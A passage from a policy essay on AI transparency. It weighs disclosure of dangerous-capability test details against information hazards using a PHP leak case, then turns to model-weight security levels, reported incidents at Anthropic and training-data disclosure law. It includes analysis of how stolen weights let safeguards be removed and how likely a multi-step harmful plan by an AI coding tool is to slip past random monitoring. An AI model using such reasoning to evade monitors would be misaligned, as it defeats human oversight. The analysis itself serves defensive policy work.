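| 20th, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers begin to circulate, without technical details |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif, a security firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly posts a video of a working attack |
| 21st, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of several more attempts |
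| 21st, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first attack tool named after the flaws |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard, a firm with advance access, releases repaired software early |
| 21st, 14:00 | PHP releases the repairs |

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the release, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream had counted 25 breached servers, in attacks that began two days after the fixes came out.

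### How well the three claims hold up

Publishing a withheld detail adds to what attackers can find for themselves, but only for a time. Calif reported the more serious consequences of one PHP flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently identified the same underlying cause that day, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). On August 24, another firm, Wiz, reported a different route of attack. If separate teams working with AI tools could find so much in two weeks, criminals with similar tools might have done so too, and Amazon's record of October 17 suggests that somebody outside this group already had. However, the detail was hard to find until the tools improved. The problem affected versions of PHP going back at least a decade, and a developer working for the PHP team noticed signs of it in 2024 but didn't find a way to exploit it.

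The same reasoning applies to dangerous capability evaluations. If a model can answer a hazardous question, an attacker with unrestricted access to the model gains little from reading the question in a report. But if filters block the answer, the attacker might learn something from the published question. Similarly, an elicitation technique that works only on a version without filters is useless to ordinary customers, but it becomes useful if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them.

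Many attackers tried to exploit the PHP vulnerability. Cloudflare, another company that handles web traffic, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. But attackers mostly lacked the ability to succeed, even with sample attack code in public. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that they needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server. In biology, far fewer people want to cause mass harm, and a published detail matters only to those with enough skill to use it but too little to manage without it. There may be very few such people. The case for secrecy in biology therefore depends much more on how much damage one of them could do than on how many there are.

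The claim that narrower sharing gives defenders what they need held up worst. Within a day of the first leak, Calif had posted its video and Chainguard had released its repaired software more than six hours early. The early release let attackers study the repair before most users could install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the self-employed consultant who posted the catalogue numbers said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, an opinion piece from the security company Akamai, points out that the industry's labels for restricted information are not legally binding and work only because participants choose to respect them.

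The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each of n recipients independently has probability x of leaking a detail, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a test detail, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 39% with fifty. Real recipients aren't independent, since one careless person can mislead several others, but the calculation shows why a "trusted network" that includes agencies, vendors and competing developers is much more likely to leak than a single reviewer.

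Still, the PHP secret held for ten weeks, from August 11 until October 20, apart from whatever lay behind Amazon's early sighting. In that time the team wrote the repairs and the packaging firms prepared to distribute them. A few weeks of secrecy may be enough if someone uses them to fix the weakness. Secrecy gives little protection to people who never install the fix, and 73% of PHP installations online were running unsupported versions. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will hurry. The PHP team had debated ways to repair the 2024 problem without settling on one, and it later called the delay an organizational failure. Outsiders might have pressed for a decision, but they did not know one was needed.

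### The thin evidence for attention hazards

Attention hazards are harder to assess than leaks of data, because the published information contains nothing an attacker can use directly. Bostrom offers a plausible mechanism but says he is not trying to determine how common or serious the harms he lists are. He also notes that trying to suppress information can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

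The PHP leak comes close to an experiment on whether attention alone is enough to prompt attacks quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the original forum post contained no technical details but revealed that the flaws let outsiders take over servers and affected versions back to PHP 5. Fastly saw no tools named after the flaws for about 13 hours, and the first one appeared eight hours after Calif's video, which proved that the attack worked. This suggests that attackers reacted more to the video than to the bare announcement.

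But the timing isn't conclusive, because Fastly was counting tools that carried the flaws' nickname, and a careful attacker would not label a tool that way. About a third of the traffic from such tools was self-labelled as defensive. Advice on temporary protection may also have leaked during the evening. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that within hours of the announcement a researcher had posted what were supposedly full details, with two sample attacks. iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked. The announcement may have prompted the researcher to look for the flaws, which would be an attention hazard, or someone may have passed the details on.

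The attention also alerted defenders. Government agencies in Australia and Europe told organizations to prepare before the repairs were available, and some organizations took their websites offline. Calculating the full effect of the attention would require subtracting the attacks that these warnings prevented, which nobody has measured.

For AI, one more disclosure probably has little effect, since the leading developers already discuss biological weapons in their model reports. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that publications on AI and biological threats can create significant information and attention hazards, and it has experts review its own publications before release. Such review is sensible for a document that names a neglected method of attack, but these hazards are a poor reason to omit a margin of error from a report whose readers already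 know that the developer tests for biological weapons.

Visible redaction could draw attention by showing where information has been withheld. This is a modest reason to omit the details without marking the gap. But an attacker learns little from a gap under the heading "biological risk" beyond what the heading already reveals, and without the gap, honest readers would not know to ask for an explanation.

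### A rule for deciding

A developer should publish a detail if

B > p × H

where B is the added value of publishing it to everyone instead of sharing it with a restricted group, p is the added probability of a harmful event, and H is the size of the harm in the same units as B. Both B and p are differences between the two policies. If a few expert reviewers would find nearly every error that the public could find, B is small even for a very useful detail. If the restricted copies would leak anyway, p is small even for a very dangerous one.

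Suppose that publishing an elicitation technique would let many more researchers check the developer's tests, that this is worth $1 million, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of harm. If publication raises the probability of such an attack by 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 and the developer should publish. If the increase is a hundred times larger, or 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million and the developer should withhold the technique. The break-even point is an increase of 1 in 10,000, where the expected harm equals the $1 million benefit.

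Nobody can measure probabilities this small by observation, so developers have to estimate them by multiplying guesses. The figure of 1 in 100,000 might come from a 1% chance that a capable group is trying, a 10% chance that the detail is new to it, and a 1% chance that the detail turns failure into success. If each guess is five times too low, the correct figure is 1 in 800. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much on every step and reach opposite conclusions about the technique.

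The size of the harm is just as important. For a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the break-even probability in this example falls to 1 in 10 million, and almost any real hazard is enough to justify secrecy. But large harms belong on both sides of the comparison, because outside scrutiny might also prevent a catastrophe, for instance by revealing that a developer's test missed a dangerous ability. If scrutiny lowers the probability of the same harm by q and has other benefits worth b, the rule becomes

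b > (p − q) × H

When q is at least as large as p, publication is better no matter how severe the harm would be. People who argue for secrecy by pointing to the scale of a possible pandemic often leave out q.

The rule therefore gives a clear answer mainly when p is close to zero, as it is for the number of questions in a test, or when the detail is plainly a working method of attack. Between these extremes, a developer has a reason to wait, because it can publish a detail later but can't take it back once published. That reason only justifies a delay, so a developer who relies on it should say when the delay will end.

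### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's guide to reporting biology tests, published in March 2025, is the AI industry's most detailed attempt to sort such information in advance. Of the 18 kinds of information it covers, 11 are in the public tier, four in the trusted tier and three in the private tier. The Forum is deliberately cautious and recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. In the decision rule's terms, developers who follow the guide look mainly at p and much less at B, so they could withhold a detail of great public value because of a remote danger.

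The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as dependent on results, meaning that a developer may treat them differently after seeing what the test found. Four of these are in the public tier: the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. The other four are full threat models, detailed interpretation, elicitation techniques and specific vulnerabilities. The Forum adds in footnotes that alarming results might also justify concealing the exact branch of biology or describing the participants only vaguely, so the treatment of more than half the list can depend on the findings.

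The Forum's advice on naming models conflicts when a publicly available model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum says that a report should name a model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts can then help with the problem. It also says that a report should not identify a model with such a weakness. The PHP team handled a similar conflict by waiting until repairs were close before publicly naming the affected software.

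Elicitation techniques are in the trusted tier because the experts could not agree to make them public. Defaulting to secrecy is reasonable if publication might cause irreversible harm, but it also lets members of an industry group keep an item out of public view by not agreeing to release it. The Forum does allow developers to publish general principles, such as whether a model had tools.

The Frontier Model Forum described the guide as preliminary and called for regular updates. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to July 31, 2026, lists no later edition, although it includes a May 2026 brief on information sharing and incident reporting. The tiers are therefore older than models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

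### Why secrecy grows as findings get worse

Under the Forum's approach, a developer publishes the most about the models it considers least dangerous, partly because some of the experts wanted more openness about claims that a model can't do something harmful. A good argument for this difference is that companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of their products against their own interest, so readers need less evidence to believe a company that says its model is dangerous than one that says it isn't.

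This argument works for the statement that a model is dangerous, but a developer that says so usually also claims that its safeguards are good enough to release the model anyway. The developer has strong reasons to want people to believe this reassuring claim. The best evidence for or against it is the details of attempts to break the safeguards, and those same details could help an attacker. The experts' exception for claims of inability does not cover this claim about safeguards.

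More and more safety arguments are likely to take this form. When a model fails a test of expert biology, its developer can argue that it lacks the dangerous ability and show the failures as evidence. Once a model beats the experts, as Sol did, the developer has to argue instead that filters, monitoring and access controls will prevent misuse. The public then loses the detailed evidence just as the argument becomes harder to check, even if the developer follows the Forum's advice in good faith.

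Developers could reduce the tendency to withhold information when results are bad by deciding what to publish before they run the test. A test's general design, the number of questions, the experts' score and the result that would count as dangerous are no more hazardous to publish when the model does well. If a developer commits in advance to publishing these details, it can still redact a dangerous finding, but readers will know that it has done so and roughly what kind of finding it was. With the Forum's results-dependent items, the developer decides what to publish after seeing the results, when embarrassment and commercial pressure are strongest.

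### Which omissions a hazard can excuse

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard and found seven criteria that none of the reports met even partly. Their grading allowed for legitimate secrecy. If a company said it had left out a detail because it was sensitive, and an outside party vouched for the missing material, they counted the item as reported. The companies could not have known this rule, since STREAM did not yet exist, but the seven gaps are at least not the result of a standard that makes no allowance for hazardous details.

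Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven individually, and safety concerns apply to them very differently:

| Missing item | What a hazard could excuse | What a report could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Naming a pathogen or a dangerous step | One question with those parts redacted |
| Full account of elicitation | Prompts or training methods that an attacker could reuse | The kinds of tools, the number of attempts and the hours spent |
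| Results that would have changed the conclusion | At most, naming the critical steps of an attack | The scores or combination of findings that would have raised the risk level |

OpenAI showed that publishing redacted questions is practical when it included some in a 2024 study of AI and biological threats. Reed and colleagues accept that safety and commercial value may both be good reasons to withhold details about elicitation.

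On a generous reading, publishing the details could help an attacker for five of STREAM's 28 criteria: the threat model, the sample question, the safeguards in force and how testers worked around them, the elicitation, and the results under other testing conditions. The remaining criteria cover details that would be of little use to an attacker, such as how the graders worked, how many times the developer ran the test, how well people did and how long staff had to consider the results. Since the reports all missed seven criteria, at least two of those omissions can't be justified on safety grounds.

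One of those two is the failure to say what would have changed the conclusion. Stating that a score above 60% would have raised the risk level does not help an attacker. Developers have other objections to such statements. They may weigh many pieces of evidence together, and the science is young enough that a fixed threshold could turn out to be wrong. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can publish an indicative set of results in advance and revise it later with an explanation. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, so it had done part of this work.

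According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI's o3 report gave the results of four biology tests. OpenAI described one as close to saturation, meaning that scores were nearing the top of what the test can measure, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. The essay argues that these results seem to suggest dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI did not tell readers why it concluded otherwise. OpenAI may have had a good explanation, perhaps that the tests covered only the easier parts of a real attack. It could have said that in general terms without identifying the harder parts.

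Google DeepMind came closer to giving a reason when it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. The company could justify keeping the names of those stages secret, because a list of the points where attackers usually fail would help an attacker. But it could have said how many stages it tested, how often the model succeeded at each unnamed stage, and what success rate would have changed its conclusion.

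## How much to reveal about the protection of model weights

Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they can't stop someone who has stolen a dangerous model's weights from misusing it. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is copied along with the weights, but Google DeepMind (2025) warned that people with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. A claim that the model is safe to deploy therefore depends partly on the developer's security, and outsiders can see very little of that.

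### Why stolen weights matter

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained how much money a thief could save by stealing a model's weights instead of training a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal. Theft is also permanent, because a developer can't recall a copy of the weights, whereas it can repair a filter after somebody gets past it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

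Good filters can't make up for weak security. If f is the yearly chance that a dangerous user gets past the filters and t is the chance that one steals the weights, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one of these happens is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − t)

Suppose that f is 2% and t is 10%. The total is then 11.8%, and perfect filters would reduce it only to 10%. In this invented case, a model report that described the filters in detail but omitted the security measures would leave out most of the risk.

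### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the enemy could capture the system without causing harm. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a design, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and easy to change. Publishing the design also lets independent experts look for mistakes.

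The principle works very well for ciphers. The US government's standard cipher, AES, has been public since 2001. Its shortest key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. OpenAI could therefore name the cipher that protects stored copies of GPT-6 Astra without helping a thief, but how employees obtain the keys is more sensitive.

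Some other defences also work after they are published. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, and a thief who knows the limit is still slowed by it. The weights take up several terabytes, and copying two terabytes would take about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second, or 23 days at 1 megabyte per second.

Random checks have a similar property. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 Risk Report that, for more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor examines at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its AI coding tool makes. If the supervisor picks actions independently and at random, a harmful plan that needs 20 actions has at most a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding every check. Publishing the rate does not reveal which actions the supervisor will pick, so the random choice plays the part of the key. (The supervisor might still fail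 to recognize a harmful action when it sees one.)

The principle doesn't fit well when a weakness comes from people or mistakes. A company can't replace its staff routines quickly. If a monitoring system doesn't flag some kind of activity, anyone who learns this can exploit it until the company fixes it. An unpatched fault is like a key, but the defender didn't choose it, may not know about it and can't change it until somebody writes a fix.

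Kerckhoffs advised against *depending* on secrecy, which still leaves room for some. To protect against state hackers, RAND advises companies to treat details of their weight security as sensitive, but also to have four independent layers of defence, so that a leak of those details would not be enough to let a thief in.

This suggests a rough division:

| Information | What readers could judge | What an attacker would gain | Publish? |
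|---|---|---|---|
| Class of attacker defended against | Which thefts the safety claim leaves out | Little | Yes |
| Standard met, and who checked | Whether the defences follow accepted practice | Little, since the standards are public | Yes |
| Audit results: date, scope, serious faults found and repaired | Whether someone competent has looked, and where | Little, once the repairs are done | Yes |
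| Network layout | How well the weights are separated from other systems | A map | No |
| Alert thresholds | How sensitive the monitoring is | Knowledge of what goes unnoticed | No |
| Open faults | How weak the defences are today | A way in | After repair |

Some reasonable questions don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, and complained that the company had not fully answered. A complete public answer would reveal part of the network's layout. But Anthropic could give Congress the answer in confidence, and it could say publicly whether such a model could reach the weights.

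### RAND's five levels

To describe the class of attacker, developers need a shared vocabulary. RAND proposed one after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal weights:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Two |
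| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

For SL5, RAND requires only that a company could plausibly claim such protection, and in 2024 it judged even that to be impossible.

A developer that publishes one of these numbers reveals nothing about its network, but the number can mean two things. RAND defines each level by its outcome and also lists measures that a system at that level would probably need. It cautions that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says it has "reached SL3" may mean that it has adopted the listed measures, or that it believes it would defeat a crime syndicate. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others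 thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. Readers would therefore learn less from a claim of SL4 than from a claim of SL2.

Companies still use RAND's security levels, though mostly to state goals. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google has created its own "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND deals with those attackers at SL3, so readers have to know both schemes to see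 how close they are.

The most ambitious document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a public draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It describes defences against an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The general architecture includes an isolated network for the weights and a physical cap on outgoing data that should work even if other defences fail. Its acknowledgements list the senior security officers of OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. People who protect weights for a living evidently think that they can publish a design for the hardest case, as Kerckhoffs would have advised. The draft doesn't reveal how far any company has got in building it.

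### What developers published in 2026

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure model weights, but allows them to redact the description to protect cybersecurity. An appendix to Anthropic's February Risk Report nonetheless gives much more than a general assurance. It lists ten controls and six categories of attack, including physical attacks and attacks through suppliers. Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its security program with three established standards. That is a weaker claim than certification by an auditor, and the appendix gives no audit results.

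The appendix is most useful on what the defences don't cover. Anthropic excludes state programs, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic means anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, whatever their skill. The security claim therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic gives no RAND level, but by RAND's definitions the claimed protection is above SL2 and below SL3. An outsider can work that out from the published text, and it is hard to see how it would help a thief.

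Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August. A security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the report's appendix on weight security, which again lists ten controls and excludes state attackers from its scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. In February, it marked redacted text at one of the ten controls. In August, it redacted caveats on six without saying which six. Caveats describe a control's limits, so readers who don't know which controls have hidden limits can't fully trust any of the ten. Anthropic may have redacted more because it wrote franker caveats.

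The same August report disclosed two failures of access control after Anthropic had fixed them. Neither involved stolen weights. In one, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found out through an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out.

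The other failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors who supply human feedback for training had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

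In February's report, which appeared in the middle of this period, Anthropic rated the relevant risk as very low. It has since raised that rating to low because, as the Next Web reports, it had not considered the contractors' platforms. Secrecy did not cause the oversight, since Anthropic couldn't have withheld a problem it didn't know about. But openness might have helped a little, because the report includes a table of the services through which people can use each model, and the contractors' platforms are missing from it. A reader who knew that AI companies pay contractors to rate their models' answers could have asked about them.

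Publishing a fault after repairing it does little harm to security and gives readers evidence about how a company fails, but it can't show how many faults the company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August disclosures, which he thought Anthropic did not have to make, but only on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra mainly describe types of security control. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions encryption, monitoring and stricter isolation. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work. A list of controls is safe to publish, but readers learn little from it unless they know which attackers the controls are meant to stop. This information matters a great deal for Astra, because anyone who stole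 the model would have a tool for breaking into other well-protected systems.

Google's public commitment leaves more to the company's judgement. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests its security by having people try to break in, and uses the results to improve it. The framework doesn't include those results, which is unsurprising for a statement of policy. The more important gap is in its rule for accepting a model's risk. The weights should have the recommended level of security, or Google may "otherwise assess" that their security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer used that comparison, they could all pass with equally weak security. An outsider who knows the recommended level therefore still doesn't know whether Google has met it.

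### The intrusion of October 2026

In early October the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic says they did not reach source code or model weights, and that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it did. According to Inc. Russia's summary of *Washington Post* reporting, Cathedral responded that it had minimized its access to data, in line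 with industry practice.

The public could have judged only part of this beforehand. Readers of the February report knew that Anthropic regarded suppliers as a possible route for an attack. From July they also knew that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommended central control of outside applications as a precaution against the theft of weights, and that the company expected to keep meeting the standard this precaution supports. They could not have known about the weak point in its handling of outside software. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and concluded that Anthropic had a gap there and could have done better.

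Anthropic's published claims were about weights, so the intrusion doesn't refute them. It is even mildly encouraging, because one of the ten controls is separating sensitive systems from the rest of the network, and the weights stayed out of reach. But nobody has shown that Cathedral seriously tried to get them, and a determined thief would have tried to stay longer than Cathedral, whose access Anthropic cut off the same day it noticed the activity.

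The published claims also covered too little. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away. It proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting this knowledge. The messages within Cathedral's reach included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models, so the intruders may have come close to valuable secrets without getting near the weights. An appendix on weight security would have given readers no basis for judging that risk.

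Anthropic was right not to publish the details before the faults were fixed. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, and the suppliers' names are still secret. It could safely have published the scope of its security audits earlier: whether outside testers had examined the business software, when they did so, and how many serious faults they found and fixed. If no tester had examined that software, readers would have known that the audits gave no assurance about it. A clean result would have deserved only modest trust, because Cathedral's own experts spent days looking and found nothing.

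## Training data and the claim of trade secrecy

A company that keeps its model weights secure can still lose much of its lead if rivals learn how it trained the model, so developers treat information about training data as a commercial asset. Their main argument for withholding it is that disclosure would hurt the company, not that it would endanger the public.

### Why people want to know about training data

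Much of the demand for disclosure goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets that give the operating limits of electronic components. This document would explain why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. A datasheet suits a single dataset with a known creator, but developers of large models combine many datasets and scrape text from vast numbers of websites, so lawmakers have asked them for a summary of the whole collection.

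Creators want to know whether a company trained on their work without permission or payment. Privacy advocates worry that models can repeat personal details from their training data, such as a private phone number. Buyers want to know about bias, which need not be political. A court brief that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic badly. The brief also cites research that found child sexual abuse images in several prominent datasets.

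Safety testers want to know whether the questions in their dangerous capability evaluations leaked into the training data. The dates of collection can help settle this, because a question written after collection ended can't have been in the data.

### What California and the European Union require

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, has applied since January 1, 2026. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve topics. It applies to developers of any size whose generative AI is available to Californians, even free of charge, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. The law sets no penalty of its own, but in *xAI's Challenge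 to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

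| Subject | California's AB 2013 | The Commission's template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; for scraped data, the top 10% of internet domains by volume |
| Size | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | One of three bands for each type of content |
| Copyright | Whether any data is protected; whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether the developer licensed data; how it respected owners who opted out |
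| Personal data | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Which AI models produced it |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | General measures for removing illegal content |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data and first used it | When it scraped data; the latest date of collection |

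The European and Californian rules differ most on scraping. A large developer that scraped two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them in Europe, whereas in California it might try to disclose only "public websites". Smaller companies in Europe must list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The European template requires little precision about the amount of data. Its middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range.

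The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that an earlier version of California's law called for a description of each dataset. It argues that the change to a high-level summary shows lawmakers recognized that a developer's selection of data might be proprietary. But lawmakers did not define "high-level", and most disputes about the law come from that omission.

### What developers have filed

The first filings in California were brief. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filing covers its systems together. The filing sorts the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a start date of around 2018. xAI's filing takes up two pages of its frontier AI framework and names similarly broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.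 Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's filing as general too, but less so than OpenAI's.

An illustrator who reads that a model was trained on "public internet data" learns almost nothing about whether that data included a particular drawing. Popular AI points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A start date of 2018 also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the data includes a test published in 2025.

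Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, completed the European template for its small model SmolLM3. It risked little by doing so, because it had already published the model's training recipe.

### What makes information a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, a trade secret must have economic value that comes from its secrecy, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. But a rival who works out the same thing independently is free to use it.

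AI companies can usually prove that they took reasonable steps to keep information secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated security breaches. It is harder to prove that the information derives value from being secret, and whether it does depends on the kind of information.

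A general list of data sources is a weak candidate for trade secrecy, because everyone in the industry knows that developers scrape the web, and website owners can often identify a developer's crawler in their traffic records. An unusual source is a stronger candidate, because a rival that learned of it could start using it too. xAI suggests in its motion that many developers would take legal data from court websites but fewer would think of the Government Publishing Office. If the developer has an exclusive license, a rival can't get the data even after learning of it, so disclosure does the developer less harm. xAI also cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so a complete list might qualify even if every item on it is well known.

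Developers have a better claim to trade secrecy for the proportions of their data mixtures. SmolLM3 began its training on 85% web text, 12% code and 3% mathematics, and by the last stage the share of code had doubled to 24%. Developers find good proportions through expensive experiments, and outsiders can't easily observe them. Hugging Face gave up any secret in SmolLM3's mixture by publishing it, but a company that keeps its mixture private could probably meet both legal elements of a trade secret.

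AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions of their training data, though xAI fears that rivals could learn from the sizes of its datasets. Reporting those sizes as general ranges makes that difficult. Suppose a developer reports between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens of web text, between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens of code, and nothing else. Code could then make up anything from 1% to 50% of the total. Even exact sizes would not show how much each dataset contributed to training, because developers often train a model on some of the data several times.

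A filtering method (the rules and software used to choose which documents to discard) probably has the strongest claim to be a trade secret. It can take months to develop, and a competitor could apply it directly to its own data. But AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose. "We removed duplicates and spam" would seem to satisfy this requirement. The law therefore requires the least detail about the items with the best claim to be trade secrets.

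### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted its summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked a federal court to block enforcement while the case continued.

xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak, and uses terms, such as "dataset", that are too vague. California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, only factual, commercial information, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

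The property claim has support in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The strength of such a claim depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI began work in the spring of 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced, and released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed it. By the time it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, the company knew what the law would require, so its claim is weaker for any data it gathered for those models after the signing. AB 2013 also lacks the trade secret exception in SB 53, which makes it easier to challenge.

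However, xAI's claims about property and vagueness weaken each other. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to show that the law requires a company's secrets. The filings by OpenAI and Anthropic add to xAI's difficulty. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts them, xAI would probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs. Accepting them could help the state defend the law, but the vaguer the summaries it accepts, the less useful the law is.

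On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI could have given these details under seal, as courts allow for trade secrets, and its own motion mentions court orders that protect AI training data. Bernal also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

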